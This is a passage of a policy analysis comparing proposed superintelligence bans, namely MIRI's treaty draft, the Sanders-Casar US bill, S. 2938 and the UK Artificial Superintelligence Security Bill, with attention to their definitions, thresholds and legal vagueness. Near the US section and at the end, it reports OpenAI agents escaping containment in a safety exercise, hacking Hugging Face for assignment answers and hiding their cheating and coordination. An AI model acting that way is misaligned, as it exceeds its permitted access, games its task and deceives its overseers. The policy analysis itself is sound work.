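|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models above the cap | Possession and use banned | May keep running | May keep running |
| Runs between the lower threshold and the cap | National safeguards | Advance report, with approval assumed after 30 days' silence | Written approval from two governments' inspectors |
| Research | No ban | Bans or controls any gain in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods | Bans or controls what would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
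| Who changes the numbers | Yearly conferences, later an agency | Majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China, by consensus |

Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the cap would fall to the lower threshold of 10²¹ after three years. Miotti's draft also bans AGI, defined as AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", which again raises the question of how many tasks count as a wide variety.

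The research ban in the draft accompanying the book is clearer than the one in MIRI's later text, but much broader. It would restrict all ten of the 10% savings. It would also restrict research into any form of AI "beyond machine learning", which read literally includes university work on rule-based planning and automated theorem proving. The later text protects more ordinary research by adding adverbs that officials have to interpret.

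### Objections and conceded costs

One commenter on MIRI's post warned that policymakers would reject a cap so far below existing thresholds, and the team replied that it had concentrated on safety rather than political feasibility. Another thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 performs that many operations in little more than a day, so no agency could enforce a limit that low, and the commenter wanted a plan that did not depend on one. If 10²⁰ FLOP is enough, the treaty's only defence is its research ban.

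Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary because limiting compute alone would leave developers free to improve their algorithms. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This supports some form of halt, but it does not show that the halt needs a research ban this vague. A narrower ban would be harder for governments to abuse.

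Scher and colleagues also list other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, giving up America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. Some critics might find the plan too lenient, since a country that kept its chips could quit the treaty and quickly train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips would give other countries more time to react, but they prefer to keep the benefits of existing models. They admit they may not have struck the best balance.

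That choice relies on existing models being safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that such models could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They write that if a model could, states would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive and perhaps impossible to verify. Their judgement is now more than a year old. Every model that developers finish before the treaty takes effect would be legal to run, so each year of delay adds stronger ones.

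### The six systems under the treaty

The results depend on when the developer trained the model. They use the compute figures assumed earlier, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the leading model and 5 × 10²⁴ for the team's smaller one.

| Test system | Trained before the treaty | Trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Legal | Depends on compute, with a possible exception |
| Driverless car | Legal | Depends on compute, but exceptions for self-driving vehicles are foreseen |
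| Leading model without tools | Legal | Prohibited |
| Same model as an agent | Legal | Prohibited |
| Team of a thousand copies | Legal | Prohibited |
| Power-grid controller | Legal | Depends on compute, with a possible exception |

The treaty would therefore stop companies from training new general agents above the cap but let today's strongest ones keep running. A company could add scaffolding to the leading model after the treaty took effect, because writing scaffolding is not a training run. The thousand copies would need the computing power of at least 1,000 H100s, so they would have to run in a declared facility, but the treaty does not limit how many copies may work together.

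The prohibition on a new team would not last long either. If the compute needed to match the smaller model falls tenfold in a year, a developer could then do it with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors can approve a run of that size, although the technical body could still pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

Using an existing agent can also be illegal, depending on the task. The agent is allowed to rebuild a company's accounting software, but finding a much cheaper way to train general models is restricted research. With the methods of 2025, inspectors can tell training from ordinary use because training needs much faster connections between chips. They would have to see what the agent is working on to tell the accounting task from the research task.

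## The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

MIRI's treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its compute limits was trying to build superintelligence, so officials would rarely have to decide whether a particular system is superintelligent. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, people could go to prison based on that decision. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), temporarily pause work on other advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

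The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The present Congress ends in January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### Two wordings in three weeks

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, gives two definitions of ASI, and a system that meets either one qualifies. The first covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems capable enough to disempower humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

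The bill's own definition is narrower, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first definition no longer covers a model that only matches human performance. Most writers call such a model AGI, but the September 3 wording would have banned it as superintelligence. Replacing "a broad range" with "most" also gives courts a clearer threshold, since "a broad range" could mean six subjects or sixty, but a court would still need an agreed list of subjects to apply it.

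Neither Stan nor Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the words "can easily be modified" when describing the later text. Those words would let prosecutors charge a company over a model that lacks a banned ability but would gain it from a week of fine-tuning. Without them, the company could sell that model and leave the fine-tuning to its customers.

Like any ban worded by outcome, the second definition is weak because a court would have to forecast a catastrophe that nobody can safely test for. The version in the summary was also oddly broad, since "undermining" a government can mean much less than overthrowing it. Read literally, it might cover a system that wrote persuasive false news. A judge would probably exclude such a system by reading the phrase only as an example of how a system might disempower humanity.

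### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a milder bill, S. 2938, in 2025. Its definition of ASI has three parts, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial site that summarizes bills.

| | Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Sanders and Casar, 23 September | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds people | Exceeds people | Superhuman |
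| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks | Across domains |
| Autonomy | Not required | Not required | Operates alone over long periods |
| Further element | Ability to disempower humanity is enough by itself | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself | Must also have the potential to modify itself to get around human control |
| Legal effect | Ban | Ban | Subject of government study |

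The definition in S. 2938 is close to Aguirre's test because it requires autonomy as well as broad, high ability. It would not cover a model that only answers questions. The self-modification element excludes fewer systems than it seems to, because it requires only the "potential" for self-modification, and an agent with a command line can usually edit its own scaffolding.

The loose definition does little harm in S. 2938, because meeting it carries no prison sentence. The Department of Energy would use the term to determine which risks to assess for Congress. The binding rules apply to "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy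 could propose a different definition of "advanced", but Congress would have to approve it.

The text on Congress.wiki defines deployment as making a system accessible outside the developer's custody. Under that definition, a company that built a superintelligence and used it only on its own premises would not have deployed it. Sanders and Casar would also ban development, which would cover that case, but their definition therefore has to work for systems still in the laboratory.

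### The pause on advanced AI

Sanders and Casar also use a compute threshold, but for the pause rather than the permanent ban. Stan reports that a summary accompanying the bill defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk and is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938.

The EU applies its threshold only to general-purpose models. If the US threshold applies to any system, as Stan's account suggests, the bill would stop large models for forecasting the weather or designing drugs as well as chatbots. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of "medical breakthroughs". Most medical models are far too small to be affected, but the drafters could protect the large ones by adding a generality test.

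The pause would begin at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Neither condition has a date. Congress would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its head, so politicians could prolong the pause by delaying either step. Companies could argue in court that the rules were already clear enough. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

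The penalties would cover violations of both the pause and the ban. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them. The penalties would also apply to attempts, which prosecutors might find easier to prove than a finished superintelligence, especially if a company had told its investors it was building one.

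Prosecutors would seldom need the definition of ASI while the pause lasted. Anyone who trained a new superintelligence with more than 10²⁵ operations would have broken the pause, and a count of operations is much easier to prove than superhuman ability. The definition would matter for models that existed before the pause, new models below the threshold, and everything built after the pause ended.

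### Precursor characteristics

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Evaluators can test for each of these before a catastrophe, so the list fits the LessWrong lawyer's proposal for a law that targets precursors.

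The consequences for a system that has one of these characteristics are less clear. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with them. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. In the earlier summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. A ban needs more precise limits than a warning sign, which only prompts officials to look more closely. A chemistry textbook gives some uplift to a person designing a weapon, so the law would have to specify how much help counts and compared with what. A ban on deception could cover a poker program that bluffs. A ban on self-modification could cover the chess program that improves by playing against itself, which Schuett's definition also covered by accident.

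### How a court could measure human-level performance

In a criminal trial, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system outperforms people. Each side would call experts with their own tests. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony, considering factors such as the method's error rate and whether other specialists accept it.

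The most developed candidate is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025). Its many authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". Its measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of human test results and which divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. The paper adapts tests designed for people to cover ten of these abilities and weights them equally in a score from 0 to 100%.

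GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 58%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. Both did well in subjects such as mathematics and reading but scored almost zero on storing long-term memories, because a model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5, so these scores illustrate the method but don't measure current AI capabilities.

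The method specifies which people to compare a system with and which domains to count, both of which the bill leaves to the court. But a court could not apply the bill using the method's total score alone. Suppose one model gets full marks in five domains and 16% in each of the other five, while a second gets 58% in every domain. Both total 58%, but the first matches a well-educated adult in five of the ten domains, one short of "most", and the second does so in none. A court would therefore have to look at the ten separate results and decide whether "human" in the bill means a well-educated adult, a typical adult or an expert.

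Much can depend on a single domain, such as memory. If a model beats people in five domains but has no long-term memory, a company might bring the system to six by adding software that saves notes to a file and retrieves them later. The Center for AI Safety reports that Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of very long inputs to make up for missing memory a "capability contortion", so they might not give full credit for a file of notes. A prosecutor would reply that the file should count because people also rely on written notes.

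### Best performance or reliable performance

Even with an agreed test, the result depends on how often a system has to succeed. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly every time, across repeated tries and rewordings, the score might drop to 85%.

If a court took 95% as the human standard, this model would meet it on a single try but fall well short on consistency. People make slips too, so a fair comparison would give them the same repeated tries. A test that counts single tries comes closer to measuring a model's best performance, while one that requires consistency comes closer to measuring its worst. The September 3 wording requires only that a system "exhibit" an ability, which suggests that its best performance is what counts.

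How reliable an AI must be to pose a danger depends on the danger. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it beyond repair, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish it only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), making it a poor replacement for a careful employee. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model finds a way into a computer network in one attempt out of ten, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one break-in (1 − 0.9²⁰).

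A law meant to prevent catastrophe should therefore judge a system by its best performance, at least on tasks that an attacker can repeat. The drawback is that the law would class a model as superhuman even if it still failed at things a child can do, and defence lawyers would show the jury those failures.

### Whether the wording gives fair notice

The US Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and courts strike down laws that don't as "void for vagueness." In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that, as the state's courts read it, required people wandering the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when police asked. Officers had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in under two years. The Court ruled against the law because it left each officer to decide what identification was good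 enough. It said a criminal law must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) dealt with a law that imposed longer sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was serious enough. The Court held that the uncertainty in estimating the risk, combined with the uncertainty about how much risk was enough, made the clause void, even though some crimes plainly qualified.

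The ASI definition also combines two uncertainties: how to compare a system with people and how many domains are enough. Under *Johnson*, clearly covering a machine better than everyone at everything would not save the definition. The prosecution would have a good answer, because the Court also said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a loose standard, such as "substantial risk", to what somebody actually did. A model is a real object that experts can test, unlike the imagined ordinary version of a crime at issue in *Johnson*.

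The phrase "can easily be modified" would weaken that answer. A judge would have to imagine a modified model, estimate its abilities and decide whether the modification was easy, which is close to what the Court rejected. A judge can also only imagine a model's ability to destroy humanity. *Kolender* raises a separate problem, because a department free to choose the tests and the human performance used for comparison could prosecute one laboratory and spare a rival with an equally strong model.

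Developers of large models are in a different position from Lawson, however. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said that business regulations may be less precise because companies can study the law and ask the regulator what it means. It also said that a law is less likely to mislead if it punishes only people who know what they are doing, and that criminal penalties call for more precision than civil ones. A company could submit its plans to the Department of Artificial Intelligence and get an answer, but only once the Department existed.

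Judges might also save the definition by reading it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the chemical weapons statute in *Bond*. American courts traditionally resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in favour of the defendant. If they decided that "most domains" meant nearly all domains, the law would survive, but it would permit systems its sponsors wanted to ban.

### Existing models and the role of experts

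One objection to the bill is that its definition may already cover models on the market. The objection is strong under the September 3 wording. The leading models answer questions in law, medicine and mathematics better than most adults can, and a jury could easily find that they match human performance across a broad range of domains. Requiring a system to exceed people in most domains helps developers little if the standard is a typical adult and the domains are mostly academic subjects.

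The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a company for building a model before the law existed, but Congress could make it a crime to keep offering that model to customers. Sanders and Casar also wanted the new agency to supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence. If the sponsors mean to ban only future systems, they could exempt models finished before a stated date, as MIRI's treaty does. The exemption would then cover those models regardless of their capabilities.

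The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, thinks the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, possibly for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. A permanent ban also makes mistakes in the definition more serious. If a pause wrongly covers a harmless system, its developer loses some time, but under a permanent ban the developer must wait for Congress to amend the law.

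Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has responded to complaints about vague definitions by saying that the law often leaves the boundaries of a category to experts. Drug law supports this. Congress lets the Attorney General temporarily add a dangerous new drug to the list of controlled substances, and the Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though people can be imprisoned for making the listed drugs. Another statute covers unlisted drugs with a chemical structure "substantially similar" to a listed drug's, and juries hear chemists argue about the similarity. The Court applied that statute in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), noting that prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew about the substance.

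The comparison with drug listing favours a bill under which the department publishes the domains, the tests, the human comparison group and the pass marks in advance. Developers would then have the same kind of notice that a published list gives to anyone thinking of making a drug. They would have no such notice if experts first disputed those things at a trial. Drug listing also starts from a molecule whose structure all chemists can determine, while AI specialists still disagree about what general intelligence is.

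### The six systems under the bill

The table uses the training figures assumed earlier, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the leading model and 5 × 10²⁴ for the team's smaller one.

| Test system | ASI, wording of 3 September | ASI, wording of 23 September | "Advanced" (10²⁵ or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No | No | Only if its own training reached 10²⁵ |
| Driverless car | No | No | Only if its own training reached 10²⁵ |
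| Leading model without tools | Probably | Depends on the people and tasks chosen | Yes |
| Same model as an agent | Probably | Depends on the same choices, but with a stronger case | Yes |
| Team of a thousand copies | Probably, if the team is one system | Depends on the same choices, and on whether the team is one system | No |
| Power-grid controller | No | No | Only if its own training reached 10²⁵ |

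As under Aguirre's test, the three narrow systems fall outside the ban on ASI because they lack breadth. The model without tools is not exempt for being passive, because the Sanders and Casar definition does not require autonomy. S. 2938, by contrast, would treat that model differently from the agent.

The result for the team is the most awkward, given what prompted the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, looking for answers to an assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination. A similar team running on a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations would be exempt from the pause. To prosecute its operator under the permanent ban, the government would have to show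 that a thousand copies and their scaffolding are one system and that together they outperform people in most domains.

The precursor list could cover the team more easily, because evaluators could catch its agents deceiving people without settling how intelligent the agents are. But if any one characteristic is enough for a ban, the list could also cover the protein-structure predictor. Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers design medicines, but it may also help someone design a toxin, and a court would have to decide whether that help counts as uplift.

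## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The bill defines superintelligence by whether a system could defeat the state, without comparing it to people. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and the second reading was set for 13 November (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government opposes the bill. Such bills very rarely become law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

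The section numbers and quotations below come from ControlAI's campaign draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Parliament lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted after Sobel's speech matches the draft, except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities".

### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

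Under section 3, an AI system counts as ASI if it could do "serious damage" to British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police as they do their work. The system doesn't have to be autonomous. It also doesn't need broad abilities or superhuman performance, so a court would not need a list of cognitive domains or a standard human for comparison.

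The damage has to result from the ability to defeat the authorities. An AI that helps a burglar avoid police patrols would not be covered, because it circumvents the police but does not seriously damage national security. Nor would a chatbot that harms millions of people with bad medical advice, because the harm does not come from getting past any authority. In less clear cases, courts would have to work out what "serious damage" and "security" mean, since the draft defines neither.

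The wording could also cover narrow weapons. For example, a jamming system might learn to blind any air-defence radar, including British ones. If an enemy obtained it, it could make the armed forces ineffective and leave the country open to attack, so it fits section 3 despite having no general intelligence. The ban binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not commission the jammer. British judges sometimes let the ordinary meaning of a defined term influence how they read its definition, so they might exclude a jammer because it is not what people normally mean by "superintelligence". Requiring generality in the definition would exclude it more reliably.

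As with other definitions based on outcomes, it is hard to prove that a system meets section 3 before the outcome occurs. Section 3 at least sets a lower threshold than the American definition, which refers to destroying or disempowering humanity. Police and intelligence staff could test whether a system can evade them on a closed network, but experts would still disagree about whether a system that did so could defeat the real authorities.

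Sobel had earlier proposed a different definition in an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The amendment would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. Its definition of superintelligence covered AI that could "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

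The amendment's definition requires autonomy, and the word "and" means that a system needs all three abilities. The jammer would fall outside it because a person operates it. But "upend international stability" is even vaguer than "serious damage", and a system that could overthrow the British government without disturbing other countries might not qualify. The vagueness matters less for an emergency power, since a wrongly closed data centre can reopen, than for the later bill, which uses its definition to send people to prison.

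### Resources, skills and accelerants

Most of the draft concerns three kinds of precursor. The Home Secretary would have to specify at least the following in regulations.

| Precursor | What the regulations must include | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, meaning measurable inputs | Compute | Designated suppliers record who gets how much, and for what purpose if they know it |
| Skills, meaning abilities that indicate a system is close to ASI | Cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take prescribed precautions, and improving a skill can be a crime |
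| Accelerants, meaning research goals that would make ASI much more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing one is a crime |

The draft sets no limit on the compute used to train a model. It defines compute as the capacity of chips designed or configured mainly for AI, so it measures how fast a customer can calculate rather than how many operations went into a model. A cloud company would have to report any customer it suspected of using its chips for an offence. Inspectors would learn where large amounts of computing power were, much as chemical inspectors learn which plants make phosgene.

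Under the bill, a system has the cyberattack skill if it can independently gain unauthorised access to computer systems. It has the financial skill if it can independently obtain enough money, credit or revenue to acquire things like infrastructure, services or staff. This is a low threshold because renting a server costs a few pounds, so a modest trading bot might meet it.

The skill of developing dangerous technology covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm". An AI that designed ordinary delivery vans by itself would fit that wording, although a court might require that the vans pose a substantial risk to the public. The manipulation skill covers persuading or deceiving people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, but not persuading them to express opinions that the European Convention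 on Human Rights protects.

None of these skills has legal effect until the Home Secretary makes the regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for making them. A government that disliked the law could therefore delay its most useful part.

Adding a new skill to the list would require a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The drafters apparently meant to require the same for new accelerants, but the relevant line of section 6 refers to the wrong subsection. Read literally, it would let a minister add an accelerant unless Parliament objected, even though pursuing one can carry a life sentence. British courts can correct obvious drafting mistakes, but they are more reluctant to do so in criminal law.

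### What it means to act independently

All four skills depend on the word "independently". Under section 5(4), a system has a capability independently if it can exercise it while the people involved do any of the following:

- play a "nominal or perfunctory" part;
- only provide resources or access, or carry out steps "at the direction of the system";
- otherwise lack meaningful direction or control over the material steps that lead to the result.

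The bill's test closes a gap in autonomy scales that classify an agent by its user's role. If an agent asks for approval before each command and its user approves nearly everything without reading it, the approval is perfunctory. The test also concerns what the system can do, so careful review by the user doesn't change the result. If the agent could have broken into a network without that review, it has the skill.

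The second item is broader than the other definitions of autonomy considered so far. Suppose the leading model, without tools, tells a user which commands to type, the user types them and pastes back the results, and together they break into a company's network. Because the user only followed the model's directions, the model has the cyberattack skill independently, even though it can't open a web page by itself. Developers therefore couldn't avoid the test by selling a model without scaffolding.

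The case is harder when the user makes some of the decisions, as when a professional security tester asks a model to list a network's weak points, chooses one, asks for help exploiting it and then decides where to go next. The tester controls the material steps. But an inspector would still need to know whether the model could have made those choices for a beginner, which the tester's session doesn't show. The inspector would have to repeat the task with a person who only follows the model's instructions.

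Section 25 would let inspectors require access to a system, test it without the developer watching and keep the detailed results secret. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to fail the test, but also harder for a developer to know in advance what an inspector will find.

### Improving a precursor skill

Section 7 creates two offences. The first is intentionally carrying out activities designed to develop an ASI system or facilitate its development. The second is carrying out activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order the destruction of the relevant models, data and hardware, except for anything needed as evidence.

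The prosecution would seldom have to prove that anyone came close to building superintelligence. Under section 7(2), activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill count as designed to facilitate ASI. For the recklessness offence, the prosecution must show a substantial risk, which section 8(2) presumes if the person's activities resulted in a material improvement or are "materially connected" with it. MIRI's treaty also presumes an attempt to build superintelligence, but it bases the presumption on a count of operations rather than on an ability.

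Even with the risk presumed, the prosecution must prove recklessness by showing that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. If the developer did not follow the prescribed precautions, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption of risk has no similar exception, so it is unclear whether a developer could rebut it by showing that its model was far from superintelligence.

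Much then depends on the word "material". Under section 13, an improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a "meaningful increase", but "meaningful" is also vague. The definition applies only to section 13, which deals with precautions, and not to the offences that carry life imprisonment.

The draft also doesn't make clear what an improvement is measured against. Section 13 refers to an increase in "the AI system's capacity", but a model trained from scratch begins with no capacity. If that is the baseline, nearly every strong general model involves a material improvement in some precursor skill. If the baseline is the developer's previous model, a company could raise its models' success rate at breaking into test networks from 10% to 60% in ten steps of five points and argue that no step was meaningful. A fixed level of skill would avoid both problems. Section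 13 lets the Home Secretary prescribe thresholds, but only as non-conclusive evidence.

Developers often discover a skill only when they test the finished model. The draft would require the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop people from reporting accidents. The scheme would be due within six months of the bill becoming law, but the offences would take effect after three. For up to three months, a laboratory that found an unexpected skill would have to decide whether to report it without knowing what protection it would get.

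Unlike an American court, a British court could not strike down the offences for vagueness. Judges would probably try to read them narrowly first. If that failed, they could declare the offences incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal laws to be reasonably clear, but the offences would stay in force unless Parliament or ministers changed them.

### A model that finds flaws for defenders

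Suppose a British security firm fine-tunes a model to find flaws in its customers' software so that they can fix them. A model that could only point to suspicious lines of code would probably lack the cyberattack skill, because finding a flaw is not the same as gaining unauthorised access. But many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, so the firm also trains the model to confirm each one by breaking into a copy of the software. With no human help beyond being given access, the model could break into 5 of 50 test machines before the training and can break into 20 afterwards.

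Each break-in during training was lawful because the firm owned the machines. But authorisation depends on the owner's consent, not on the model, and the same technique works on a machine whose owner has not agreed. The model has therefore improved at independently gaining unauthorised access, and most experts would call its rise from 10% to 40% meaningful.

The firm designed the training to produce that improvement, so its managers appear to have committed the intentional offence. Under section 7(3), intending to produce "benefits of any kind" is no defence. An engineer who worked on the project would also be liable unless they could show, among other things, that they couldn't reasonably have known what they were contributing to.

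If the firm had rewarded the model only for finding flaws, and its ability to break in had improved as a side effect, the prosecution would have to use the recklessness offence. The court would presume a substantial risk and then look at the firm's precautions. The precautions would have to cover skills likely to carry over into a precursor skill, so the firm would have had to manage flaw-finding itself as a risk.

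The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the same problem by permitting the use of toxic chemicals for work on protection against chemical attack, in quantities that fit that purpose. ControlAI's draft has no defensive exemption. Since the ban binds the Crown, government cyber defenders would face the same difficulty as the firm. A licence for defensive work could solve this, with conditions on who may use the model and how the firm protects its weights. Without one, the bill would prohibit some work that helps protect the country's computers from attacks, possibly including attacks by AI.

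### An AI that runs its own training experiments

An AI in a laboratory might read the results of past training runs, propose a hundred new experiments, write the code, train small models and keep the best method. Section 6 treats automated AI research and development as an accelerant when systems do it to a substantial extent while "acting with material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage.

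A laboratory is pursuing an accelerant if a researcher sets a general goal on Monday and reads the results on Friday. Section 14 makes pursuing an accelerant a crime in itself, with the same penalties as developing ASI. The prosecution does not have to show that the experiments succeeded or that the models were large.

If the researcher instead approves the list of experiments each morning, the AI probably lacks material autonomy, even if the approval takes only a minute. Section 5 discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but the test in section 6 has no such wording, so a laboratory could argue that any approval is enough. A judge might reply that signing a list unread is not approval. Copying section 5's wording into section 6 would settle the question.

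The accelerant rule could also cover ordinary work. A student who trains an image classifier on a laptop may use a program that picks the next settings to try from the results of earlier attempts. The program selects experimental designs and optimises an AI system, and the draft lists both as automated research. A court might accept the student's choice of the range of settings beforehand as advance approval, but the draft has no minimum amount of compute below which the work would be exempt.

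MIRI's treaty restricts research according to what it might discover, while ControlAI's draft restricts it according to who directs the work. An inspector can check who directs the work more easily, by comparing the laboratory's approval records with its experiment logs, but the rule matches the danger less closely. It allows a human researcher to look for a way to cut training compute tenfold, yet prohibits an AI acting alone from looking for a saving of 1%.

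### Systems whose behaviour is specified in advance

Every offence based on ASI or a precursor skill requires an "AI system". Section 2 defines this as a system that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or to its surroundings "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". The definition avoids the sundial problem, since a sundial's designer determines everything it does. It also excludes a thermostat and a tax program that applies written rules.

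A developer could try to stretch this exclusion by claiming that a trained model's file of parameters fully specifies its behaviour. The parameters are fixed once training ends, and if nobody adds randomness, the same input normally produces the same output. But the training program set the billions of numbers in that file, and the developers didn't choose them or know what behaviour would result. On the natural reading, the developers specified the training method and not the behaviour, so the model is an AI system.

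The bill does not cover a system whose behaviour really is fully specified, however dangerous, such as a hand-written computer worm that follows a fixed plan to shut down police radios. This gap is small, because other criminal laws already cover worms and people are unlikely to be able to write out in advance everything a superintelligence would do.

A proof about a system's behaviour does not usually specify that behaviour fully. The engineers of the power-grid controller have proved that voltage and frequency stay within limits, but its trained component chooses among many commands inside those limits, and nobody specified which one it will choose. The word "fully" therefore keeps the controller within the definition of an AI system. This alone has little effect, because the bill bans only ASI systems and certain work on precursors.

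### The government's refusal

Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government rejected a ban, saying it was not the "right approach", but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. According to Stan, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking for support. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

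Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, says Narayan overstated the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other material usually risk a civil claim rather than prosecution. Copyright also has nothing to do with whether a model can attack the state. The shortage of data centres is a better reason to think that nobody will build superintelligence in Britain soon, but building more would end that shortage. If Narayan were right on both points,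 a ban on ASI itself would burden Britain very little. The rules on precursors would be a greater burden because they also affect firms that fine-tune existing models.

Sobel bases his case for the bill on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he calls it "a threat actor in its own right", dangerous to the country that builds it as well as to others. That explains why section 3 reads like a description of a hostile power. He cites the OpenAI systems that escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and argues that a kill switch is useful but does not solve the problem of systems more capable than the people guarding them. He accepts that the bill may not produce an international agreement by itself.

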